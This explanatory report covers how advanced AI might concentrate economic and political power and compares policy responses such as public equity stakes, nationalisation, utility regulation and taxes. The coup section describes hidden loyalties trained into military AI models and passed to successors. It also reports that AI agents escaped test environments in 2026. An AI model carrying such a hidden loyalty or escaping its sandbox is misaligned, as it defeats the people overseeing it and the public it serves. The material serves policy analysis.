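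When AI improves faster, the same lead in time produces a larger lead in ability. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another. If AI doubles in ability once a year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable. But if progress then stalls, the rival reaches the same level six months later, so the leader has only six months to use its advantage. It would probably also need new chips during that time, which other companies and countries make.

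Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to get this far, because its home government starts with much more force, can watch what the company does and can take it over. A government project has no domestic authority above it, although other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless it shared its AI.

*What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxes and territory. An AI monopolist that obeys court orders is not a singleton. A democratic world republic could be one even if it contained thousands of competing steel mills, so the number of powers at the top does not determine whether prices or government orders allocate the steel.

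Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers cannot. Two rival states might both prefer to test their AI weapons for another year, but neither dares to wait because the other might not. A single authority could make both wait. But if this authority turned bad, nobody outside it could resist it, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

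### Seizing power without followers

People who want to take over a country by force have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered commandos to storm the Russian parliament, and the commandos refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

Advanced AI might help a person or small group seize power in any of three ways. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later buys, and the model might pass that loyalty on when it helps to train its successors. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to an AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. The plotters could be executives or politicians,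 so the same methods could lead to private rule or to dictatorship by the state.

All three scenarios require AI that does what the plotters want. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in 2026, so plotters who relied on such systems would be taking a large risk. This is only limited reassurance, because AI that disobeyed the plotters might not obey the public either.

Concentration of power is also a concern in the debate over whether Western countries should combine their AI efforts in one project. A single project might end the race between American companies and make their secrets easier to guard. Hadshar and Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), were unsure how large these benefits would be, and tentatively opposed the idea because it would put so much power in one place. Forethought's 2026 note assumes instead that the first project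 might become a world government regardless of anyone's intentions. In that case, it favours putting a coalition of democratic governments in charge, because if one member turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. The note acknowledges that countries outside the coalition might steal the AI or attack its data centres to avoid coming under the coalition's rule.

### Many competing powers

A multipolar economy would arise if rivals continued to catch up as quickly as they did in 2026 and several countries kept their own AI suppliers. Market prices would determine how steel and compute were divided among many firms, most of them probably run by AI.

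Competition between suppliers would make AI cheap, which would help customers but hurt the people whose work it does. Suppose AI can do an hour of a lawyer's work at a running cost of $2, while lawyers charge $60. A monopolist might charge $59, and lawyers could keep some of their clients by charging slightly less. Competing suppliers would cut the price to about $2, and lawyers would have to match that or stop working. Customers would save $58 an hour instead of $1, but lawyers with no other income would be much poorer.

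The economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of this kind in *The Age of Em* (2016). Software copies of human brains do nearly all the work, and because anyone can copy a good worker, wages fall to roughly the cost of running a copy. The economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans who have investments live on them.

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* considers what would happen if such competition continued for a long time. A being that spends part of its income on music or friendship grows more slowly than one that spends everything on work and copying itself. Eventually the economy might be immensely productive but contain nobody who enjoyed anything. In his note on singletons, Bostrom suggests that a single power could prevent this by changing which kinds of behaviour succeed.

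*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar outcome, in which people lose influence without copied brains, a sudden leap in technology or AI systems plotting against them. American consumers account for about 70 per cent of the country's spending, and about 60 per cent of its income goes to workers, so firms do well mainly by hiring people and selling to them. If AI does the work, the wages stop and firms sell more to one another. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't.

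People could grow richer for a while even as they lost influence. Suppose total income rises from 100 to 1,000 and households' income rises from 60 to 90. Households can then buy 50 per cent more of any good whose price has not changed. But their share of all spending has fallen from 60 to 9 per cent, and if every buyer spends the same fraction of income on land, their share of the land has fallen by the same amount. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this loss of influence relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when AI-run firms bid so much for land and energy that people can no longer afford food or heating.

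The argument's weak point is the question of who would own the firms that bid for the land. If people own them, somebody benefits from the profits and can spend them on something else. The argument therefore works best if owners lose control of their companies, or if AI systems come to own property, which the law could forbid for as long as people controlled the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that companies would use their growing wealth to change the law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to the assumption, common in such scenarios, that technological progress continues without interruption. If AI stopped improving while people were still needed to repair power lines, for example, the repairers could demand high wages.

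Competition between states also protects people, as Bostrom explains in his list of a singleton's dangers. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to a better example abroad, as happened with East Germany. A singleton would remove these checks unless it deliberately let different societies exist inside it.

But these protections only work if people can move and rivals cannot destroy one another. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) expects competing AI systems to create an "anarchic free-for-all" by default. It proposes that AI systems with different goals join forces to restrain any that turn dangerous, much as citizens give a state the sole right to use force. It warns that such an alliance could concentrate power or collude. The attempt to limit competition would then have produced a single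 dominant power.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

A government might respond to either danger by taking control of the economy. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) discusses how AI would affect governments, using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state that can suppress its citizens, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or provide basic services.

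*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score the history of several countries. In these scores, Iran after 1979 and China after 1949 leave the corridor, where the powers of state and society are balanced, because the state becomes too strong. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both state and society stay weak. These results match Acemoglu and Robinson's book, but the models may well have learned from the book, so the match is poor evidence for the theory.

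AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Bullock and colleagues expect cheap monitoring to let governments consistently enforce rules they used to enforce only occasionally. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. A traffic officer can ignore a harmless case, but the software behaved the same way in every car and left a record. A planner with such records from factories could punish every late delivery of steel, even one delayed because the mill had lent its generator to a hospital.

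Citizens and companies can also use AI to hide their business from the state. An AI adviser could set up a chain of companies too complex for the tax office to trace, and billions of AI agents could trade faster than officials could check. If a state can no longer tax or police this trade, private companies may start to provide their own courts and guards. AI that weakens the state would therefore lead towards monopoly or many competing powers, even if the government had intended to plan the economy.

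### An AI that runs the economy

The most detailed scenario for benevolent state direction is *Max*, a thought experiment by the law professor Parson (2020). In it, an AI called Max has unlimited computing power and the job of running the economy for the public good. People still choose what to buy, firms still exist, and some goods are still scarce.

Parson compares three versions of Max. Quantity Max tells each firm what it will receive and what it must make. Parson rejects it because human managers could still cut quality, divert materials or mistreat workers where Max could not monitor them. Price Max sets all prices and leaves firms to decide how to respond. It would set more prices than Lange's planning board, which Parson notes left wages and the prices of consumer goods to the market. Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and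 then adds a tax or subsidy. If a tonne of steel sells for $600 and making it causes $80 of pollution damage, the buyer pays $680. Max would also remove the extra profit a firm makes from having no rivals.

Parson prefers Pigovian Max because markets supply the starting prices, so Max needs less information. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects that plans such as Parson's ignore how property, prices and profit create information and guide innovation. This is a strong objection to Quantity Max, but less so to Pigovian Max, which keeps property, prices and profit. Even under Pigovian Max, though, a firm may look less hard for profits it expects Max to take.

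Someone would still have to tell Max what counts as the public good. Parson suggests that voters or legislators set only four numbers: how much to favour the worst off, how much weight to give the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how much material goods matter compared with things like a clean environment. They could debate these numbers in an election but could not use them to favour a particular company, such as a shipyard. However, many technical steps lie between the numbers and individual prices, such as the price of steel, and anyone who could manipulate those steps even slightly would gain enormous wealth or power. Parson offers little protection against this beyond openness, vigilance and a way to appeal.

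Parson doubts that a country would vote for Max without a severe economic crisis, since firms that profit from pollution or market power would resist. State enterprises or small communities could try it first, but they would have to stop members from trading outside the system whenever Max's prices differed from those elsewhere. His remaining route begins with private monopoly. If a few companies came to plan most of the economy and the public found this intolerable, the state could take over their software and data. The software would then need new goals, because a company has no reason to make its AI measure pollution or people's well-being.

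### The intelligence curse

In a state-directed economy, the government would decide who received the income, and people without jobs might have little to offer in return. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, argues that powerful people and institutions would stop investing in ordinary people once AI did the work. It makes the same comparison with oil-rich states as *Gradual Disempowerment*.

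Suppose national income is 100, and the government takes 30 per cent of income from labour and 15 per cent of income from capital:

| | Labour earns 60 | Labour earns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on labour income | 18 | 3 |
| Tax on capital income | 6 | 13.5 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 16.5 |
| Workers' part of revenue | 75% | 18% |

In an earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago gives education as an example of an investment that would stop paying off. If a school programme costs 1 and raises workers' earnings by 10 per cent, it brings in 1.8 of extra tax when labour earns 60, but only 0.3 when labour earns 10. A ruler who cares only about revenue would fund the programme only in the first case.

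Growth could replace the lost revenue. If total income rose from 100 to about 145, the government would again collect 24 at the same tax rates. If income rose sixfold, labour's tenth would be 60, and the school programme would again bring in 1.8. A fall in labour's share is therefore not enough to cause the curse, which depends on how much workers earn in total and on what else the ruler could buy. But a ruler in that larger economy might get a far better return from a data centre than from a school.

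Voting gives rulers another reason to serve people who do not work. Pensioners pay relatively little tax on earnings, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that elections have always had other forces behind them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to pay, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. If AI replaced the workers and the soldiers, a government that cancelled an election would have less to fear. The paper adds that using the state to share out AI's profits worsens this problem, because citizens then rely for their income on a state that no longer depends on them.

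Resource-rich countries have done better than the term "resource curse" suggests. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) that natural resources held back growth only in countries with poor institutions. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens very little say in government but provide free health care and secure jobs, so people can lose power without losing their income.

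Norway is an imperfect test because its government taxes wages as well as oil, and it has always needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and oil platforms. No state has yet been able to run with almost no work from its people. The examples suggest that a country that had strong institutions before transformative AI arrived would have a better chance of keeping them, and that a dictatorship would have little reason to become more generous.

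### Who would own the machines

When workers' share of income falls, the share going to owners of capital rises. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute or a war intervenes. They think he was wrong about the past. When there are too few workers to use extra hammers, the hammers lose value and each worker becomes more valuable, so accumulating capital raised wages and lowered the return on wealth.

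Robots can hold their own hammers. Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, if capital per worker becomes k times as large, then

new ratio of capital income to labour income = old ratio × k^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital earns 40, labour earns 60, and capital per worker quadruples. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5, the ratio of capital's income to labour's falls to a quarter, and capital's share of total income drops from 40 to 14 per cent. If σ is 2, the ratio doubles and capital's share rises to 57 per cent. In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses how full automation would move the economy from the first case to the second.

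If returns stay high, differences in saving compound. Suppose two families each have $1 million earning 10 per cent a year. One reinvests 80 per cent of its income and the other reinvests 20 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 8 and 2 per cent a year. After thirty years they have about $10.1 million and $1.8 million. In Patel's summary of Trammell and Patel, the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors eventually end up "controlling all the galaxies".

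The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the argument mixes several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment loses value. The rate at which equipment loses value can determine whether its owner's fortune grows. A chip that earns 30 per cent of its price a year and loses 20 per cent of its value has a net return of 10 per cent. If better chips make it lose 30 per cent, the net return falls to zero and the fortune stops growing.

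Even full automation might not send all income to the owners of capital. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) models an economy in which machines gradually take over every task, and derives a condition that determines whether capital owners end up with all the income. In some such economies, workers keep a share.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects more generally that economists debating AI's future often leave their most important assumptions unstated. The thirty-year calculation assumes, for example, that property law survives. A family can own a tenth of the world's robots only if courts and police, or the robots themselves, respect its claim. In an AI monopoly, the firm might ignore its shareholders, and in a state-directed economy, the government could take the robots. Runaway private wealth is therefore mostly a risk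 when many powers compete, or when a monopoly still obeys the law.

Inequality between countries could also grow. Poor countries have often caught up by offering cheap labour to foreign factories, and one question in Trammell's interview is whether that route would close. Another is whether autocracies could outgrow democracies. They might if growth depended mainly on building more machines, because a dictator can force up investment, as the Soviet Union did. If capital returns 20 per cent a year, an economy that reinvests half of its capital income grows by 10 per cent a year, and one that reinvests a quarter grows by 5 per cent. If both start at the same size, the first is twice as large as the second after fifteen years. However, Soviet growth slowed once adding machines was no longer enough, and growth in an AI economy could also depend on finding out which machines to build.

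### The three arrangements compared

| | AI monopoly | Many competing powers | State-directed economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it arises | One firm's AI improves faster than rivals can copy it | Rivals keep catching up, and several countries have their own AI | A government takes over a dominant firm or keeps crisis powers |
| How it allocates goods | Budgets inside the firm | Market prices, mostly between AI-run firms | Orders, or prices that the state sets or adjusts |
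| Who receives the income | The firm's owners | Owners of capital, land and energy | Whoever the rulers favour |
| What keeps it stable | A secret lead, enough chips and a tolerant government | Fast copying and balanced military strength | Surveillance, and AI in place of disobedient officials |
| What could break it | A leak, a rival's discovery or a state takeover | A lead too large to copy, collusion or war | False information, capture by a faction or stronger rival states |

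Monopoly looks the least stable of the three as long as governments keep their current powers. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post on American policy, argues that existing national security law is already enough for the government to take control of AGI, and that informal pressure would be even easier. A company close to monopoly would therefore probably become part of a state-directed economy, unless it captured the state first. The government could also break the company up, as it did AT&T, and so move the economy back towards competition.

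Competition could give way to state direction without a monopoly forming first. If most people lost their wages to AI, voters might ask the government to share out the profits. A government that collected and spent most of the national income would decide many of the main uses of capital. A military race could have the same effect, because each state would want its AI companies to prioritize weapons.

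Control of a state-directed economy can also pass to private owners. In 1995 the Russian government, short of money, gave a few bankers stakes in some of its largest oil and metal companies in return for loans, and the bankers acquired most of them cheaply. A ministry that relied on one company's AI might hand over power more gradually, by approving whatever the AI recommended. A state could also loosen its plan deliberately, as China did from 1978. China's leaders had neighbours to learn from and foreign markets to sell to, but the rulers of a singleton would have neither.

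### Estimates of likelihood

Bostrom wrote in 2005 that life originating on Earth was more likely than not to form a singleton eventually. He set no date, and his claim does not forecast monopoly or planning, since a singleton could contain monopoly, competing powers or state direction. He based the claim partly on a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. More recent history is less clear, since the United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and now has 193.

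Other estimates are even less precise. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes a world in which AGI radically concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome. He thinks great abundance and freedom are also possible. Forethought considers an explosive improvement in AI "fairly likely" but gives no probability that one project would then rule the world.

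When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, more than 70 per cent said authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Just over 70 per cent said the same about AI making economic inequality worse. The answers measure how worried the researchers were, and a person can reasonably worry a lot about something with only a one in ten chance of happening.

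## Proposals for dividing roles between market and state

Reducing inequality and preventing dictatorship call for opposing policies. A government can spread AI's income more widely by taxing AI companies or owning part of them, but a government that controls these companies also has more ways to control its citizens. Four questions help to judge any proposal: who decides how people use AI and other capital, who owns the companies, who receives the income, and what limits the state's power.

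| Proposal | Who decides allocation | Who owns the companies | Who receives the income | Main check on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent public fund | Company managers | Mostly private investors | Mostly investors | The stake is too small for control |
| Half public ownership | Managers, subject to public votes | Investors and the public equally | Investors and the public equally | A commission drawn from both parties |
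| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | The treasury | Elections and courts |
| Utility regulation | Customers, at regulated prices | Investors | Investors, up to a permitted return | Public hearings and appeals |
| Competition remedies | Markets | Investors in several firms | Investors, and customers through lower prices | Courts |
| Public compute | An agency, for its own chips only | Investors, apart from those chips | Researchers, as cheap compute | Private suppliers remain |
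| Licensing | Markets, among approved models | Investors | Investors | Published rules and appeals |
| Taxes on capital or compute | Markets | Investors | Investors and the treasury | The legislature sets the rates |

### A public share in AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay them the returns directly. The Decoder reports that the fund would invest in AI companies and in the wider economy, and that OpenAI admitted the gains might otherwise concentrate in a few firms like itself. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the company did not say how large the fund would be, who would pay for it or who would run it. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports the fund, arguing that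 wealth will mostly go to whoever owns the machines, so more people should own them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more specific in private. According to Semafor, he offered the Trump administration shares in the company in 2025, and imagined a cross between Alaska's oil fund and Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that he wanted every leading American developer to give 5 per cent of its shares to a single fund. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

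On 5 June, an enthusiastic President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and make them "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Republican strategists had been watching polls showing that Trump's supporters were growing more uneasy about AI, though people can dislike AI without wanting the government to own it. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out of the talks. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, opposed public stakes and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

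The sums per person are small. Five per cent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, which would give each of about 270 million American adults a single payment of $185. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5 per cent of their value every year, each adult would get about $9 a year.

| Company and valuation | 5 per cent stake | Per adult, once | Per adult each year, at a 5 per cent payout |
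|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in March 2026, $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $158 | $8 |
| OpenAI's latest target, $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $231 | $12 |
| Anthropic at its offer price, $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $278 | $14 |
| Anthropic at its first trade, $2 trillion | $100 billion | $370 | $19 |

The first Anthropic figure and OpenAI's target come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and the $2 trillion figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's shares then rose from about $82 to over $110 in the week to 1 December, which would have added about $25 billion to the value of a 5 per cent stake. Even at the highest valuations in the table, stakes in both companies would pay each adult only about $30 a year, and the companies would have to become thirty times as valuable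 for that to reach $900.

### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that these companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth. Altman told Sanders that he supported public equity but not at 50 per cent, according to Fortune (2026).

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. Any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would owe a one-time tax of half its equity, payable in shares. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their votes to block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the members from a list that Congress supplied, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have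 90 days to separate them, whereas AT&T had almost two years to prepare for its break-up.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A yearly payout of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. At December's valuations, half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $1.6 trillion, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies. The bill also covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics.

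But shares produce cash only when companies pay dividends or the owner sells. If the companies kept their profits to buy chips, the fund would have to sell 5 per cent of its shares every year. The public's stake would fall below 25 per cent after 14 years, whatever happened to the share price. The first year's sales of $350 billion would be nearly four times the $93.5 billion that Anthropic raised in its public offering.

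Sanders's office adds in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. This is only partly true. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if the shares lost half their value, everyone's $1,000 would also fall by half.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, has called the plan unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, so courts would have to decide whether taking half a company counts as a tax. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

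### What Alaska and Norway did with oil

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. Alaska's fund has over $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals. Norway's much larger fund also began with oil money, and the government normally spends only the fund's expected return, currently about 3 per cent a year.

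Both governments already had a claim to the oil, and both used the proceeds to buy shares in thousands of companies across many industries. Norway's fund buys no shares in Norway. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind these funds. A fund that held only AI shares would also be a risky source of income. Still, if AI takes most people's wages, AI companies will probably be worth a great deal, so their shares could insure people against that loss. The insurance would fail if competition kept AI cheap and the profits went to the owners of land and energy. OpenAI's more diversified fund would protect people better in that case.

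Income paid out through a fund is still subject to politics. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore it, but later dividends varied from year to year with the state's budget.

### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns shares in an AI company it regulates has a conflict of interest, which Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If safety officials delayed a new model and the delay cut the value of a $2 trillion company by 10 per cent, a government with 5 per cent of the shares would lose $10 billion, and one with half would lose $100 billion. Voters who received dividends would lose too. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a state with a large stake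 would never let the companies fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that this is part of the attraction for AI companies, which may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

Evidence for this worry comes from more ordinary industries. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared public and private organisations under American clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the laws more often and were less likely to pay a penalty.

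The US government has some of this conflict even without owning shares, because it taxes American companies' profits at 21 per cent. A passive 5 per cent stake would add little to the conflict, but half the voting shares would add much more, including a reason to limit competition. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic would be good for customers, but an owner of half of each company would lose money on both. The bill requires its commission to promote both fair competition and financial solvency, which would often conflict.

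Norway tried to reduce such conflicts in its oil industry by giving policy, regulation and commercial operations to three separate bodies. Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller studied ten oil-producing countries in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011) and found that this separation worked where officials were capable and political parties really competed, but did not help much in countries with weak institutions. This suggests that an independent AI regulator would work best in countries with strong institutions, and that these countries need one least.

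Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, raise the opposite worry, that a handful of companies will remake work and public debate without the public having any say. They also point out that the government's shares in Intel were worth five times what it had paid, but they criticise the Trump administration for making deals with more than two dozen companies with little public debate.

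Companies can also become too important to regulate even if the public owns no stake in them. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, according to Reuters, so its failure would hurt many suppliers. A government might feel it had to rescue the company, and would then share the losses without having shared the profits. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still do so with other money.

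### Full nationalisation

Under full nationalisation, the government would own the leading developers and decide how their compute was used. Charles Jennings, who used to run an AI company, proposed this in Politico in 2023. A single owner could stop companies from racing one another, guard their models more closely and delay a dangerous release without having to win a lawsuit.

At December's valuations, buying OpenAI and Anthropic would cost the federal government about $3.25 trillion, nearly half of what it spends in a year. Seizing them without an act of Congress would be legally risky. In 1952 President Truman took over the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without congressional approval.

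The main objection to nationalisation is that nobody outside the government could pursue an idea the government had rejected, or refuse to help it act against its citizens. A government can address the first problem by setting up competing organisations of its own. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. But the laboratories served one customer with a fairly clear aim, and their competition did nothing to limit the power of the government that owned both. Neither Trump's remarks nor Sanders's bill goes as far as nationalisation.

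### Utility-style regulation

If one company did end up supplying most advanced AI, the government could leave it in private hands and regulate it like an electricity network. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman recommend rules of this kind in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Traditionally, a commission works out how much revenue the company may collect:

allowed revenue = running costs + loss in value of equipment + r × value of equipment

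where r is the permitted rate of return. Suppose the company has equipment worth $100 billion that lasts five years, running costs of $30 billion and a permitted return of 10 per cent. It may then collect 30 + 20 + 10 = $60 billion a year. If it sells 30 billion hours of compute, the average price is $2 an hour.

The company can gain by persuading the commission that its chips wear out sooner. If the commission accepts a lifespan of three years instead of five, the yearly loss in value it recognises rises from $20 billion to $33 billion, and the price rises to about $2.44. The company may also buy equipment it doesn't need. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this is profitable whenever the permitted return is higher than the cost of capital. If investors would accept 7 per cent, every unnecessary $1 billion of chips earns them an extra $30 million a year.

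Regulators can instead cap the price and let the company keep whatever it saves. That works if they can predict roughly how fast costs will fall. But AI prices have been falling so fast, and at such different rates for different tasks, that any cap would soon be either too high to restrain prices or low enough to ruin the company.

A rule against discrimination requires less information. The company would have to sell compute to a hospital on the same terms as to its own drug-design division. It could still evade the rule by charging both a very high price, since the division's payment would only move money within the company. The rule would therefore work best if the company had to separate the division. In the United States, this kind of regulation for AI models remains a proposal. It would suit a slow-moving monopoly better than the industry of 2026, in which the lead passed between three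 companies.

### Competition remedies and interoperability

A competition authority can block mergers, ban exclusive contracts or break up a company. It can also require interoperability, which lets customers easily combine products from different companies or switch between them. A business that has used one supplier's AI agents for a year may have its instructions, records and connections to other software stored in that supplier's format, which makes it harder to switch.

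Suppose a clinic pays $100,000 a year for a service that a rival provider offers for $80,000, but switching costs $50,000. The clinic would need two and a half years to recover that cost, and by then both products would be out of date. If a common format cut the switching cost to $5,000, the clinic would recover it in three months.

Telephone companies faced a similar change in 1993, when American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers if they changed supplier. Brian Viard found in 2007 that AT&T responded by cutting its margins on contracts that included toll-free calls. The result is encouraging, but a telephone number is much easier to transfer than what an AI agent has learned about a clinic.

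Critics can object that easy switching does not make a leading model cheaper to develop. If only one company can afford to build the next model, customers will have no alternative to switch to. A common format could also hold back better designs, or give attackers a single weakness to exploit. Supporters can reply that a new company is easier to finance when it can win customers quickly, and that regulators could start with a common format for records and instructions, which change less than the models do.

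There is already a case for watching the market closely. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's share of businesses' spending on direct access to language models at 55 per cent, which alone adds over 3,000 points to that market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. A supplier that owns part of one customer may be tempted to favour it when chips are scarce.

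Courts have begun to apply such remedies to AI. In September 2025, an American judge who had found that Google held an illegal search monopoly barred the company from making exclusive contracts for its Gemini app as well as its search engine. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become serious competitors. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether to apply its rules for dominant platforms to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

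### Public compute

The state can also buy its own chips and lend them to people whom private suppliers neglect. In the United States, a pilot of the National AI Research Resource has given researchers access to computers, data and models since January 2024, with contributions from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. California's 2025 AI safety law set up a group to design a public cluster called CalCompute. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027.

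A university with a small share of public compute can test other people's models and adapt open-weight ones, which limit what private suppliers can charge. It cannot train a leading model, and the usual objection is that public compute is too small to matter. A US federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource, about 7 per cent of the cost of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre.

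Public compute also creates a small planning problem, because somebody has to choose between a cancer study and a climate model. American food banks solved a similar problem without favouring the richest users. Until 2005, the national organisation now called Feeding America offered donated food to local food banks in turn, without knowing what they already had. It then gave each food bank an allowance of artificial money, based on how many poor people it served, and let them bid for truckloads. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system, reports that food banks with plenty of fresh produce saved their allowance for foods they lacked. A public cluster could similarly give research groups tokens to bid for computing time. Prices would then determine which work ran first, within budgets set by the state.

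### Licensing

In May 2023, Altman asked Congress to create a licensing agency. Under such a system, a developer would have to show that a powerful model met safety standards before releasing it. The state would decide which models could be sold but leave the market to decide who used them.

Licensing can protect the companies it is meant to control from smaller competitors. If testing costs $20 million, a developer with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $40 million spends half. Supporters of licensing reply that the rules can exempt smaller models and companies. Exemptions based on size would become less safe if small developers could copy dangerous abilities cheaply.

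How the licence works may matter more than whether one is required. A statute with published tests, a deadline of perhaps 30 days and a right of appeal would look like stronger regulation than the informal American controls of 2026, but it would give officials less room to punish companies.

### Taxes on capital or compute

A tax can raise the same money as a public stake without making the state an owner. Out of every $100 of profit, an American company pays $21 in federal tax at the standard rate, which leaves $79 for shareholders. A 5 per cent stake entitles the public to about $4 of that. Raising the tax rate from 21 to 25 per cent would bring in the same amount. Matching the 50 per cent stake that Sanders proposes would require a tax rate of about 60 per cent.

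A state shareholding can raise money when a profit tax would not, because the state could still sell its shares in a company that reports no taxable profit. A tax also gives the state no vote in the company. Whether that is the tax's main weakness or its main attraction depends on whether one worries more about the power of companies or of governments.

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists several options, including higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI, as well as taxes related to automated labour, but it doesn't propose any rates. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become more important as AI replaces labour. If AI systems later used most of the economy's output, taxing what people consume would no longer raise enough, and governments would have to tax the systems.

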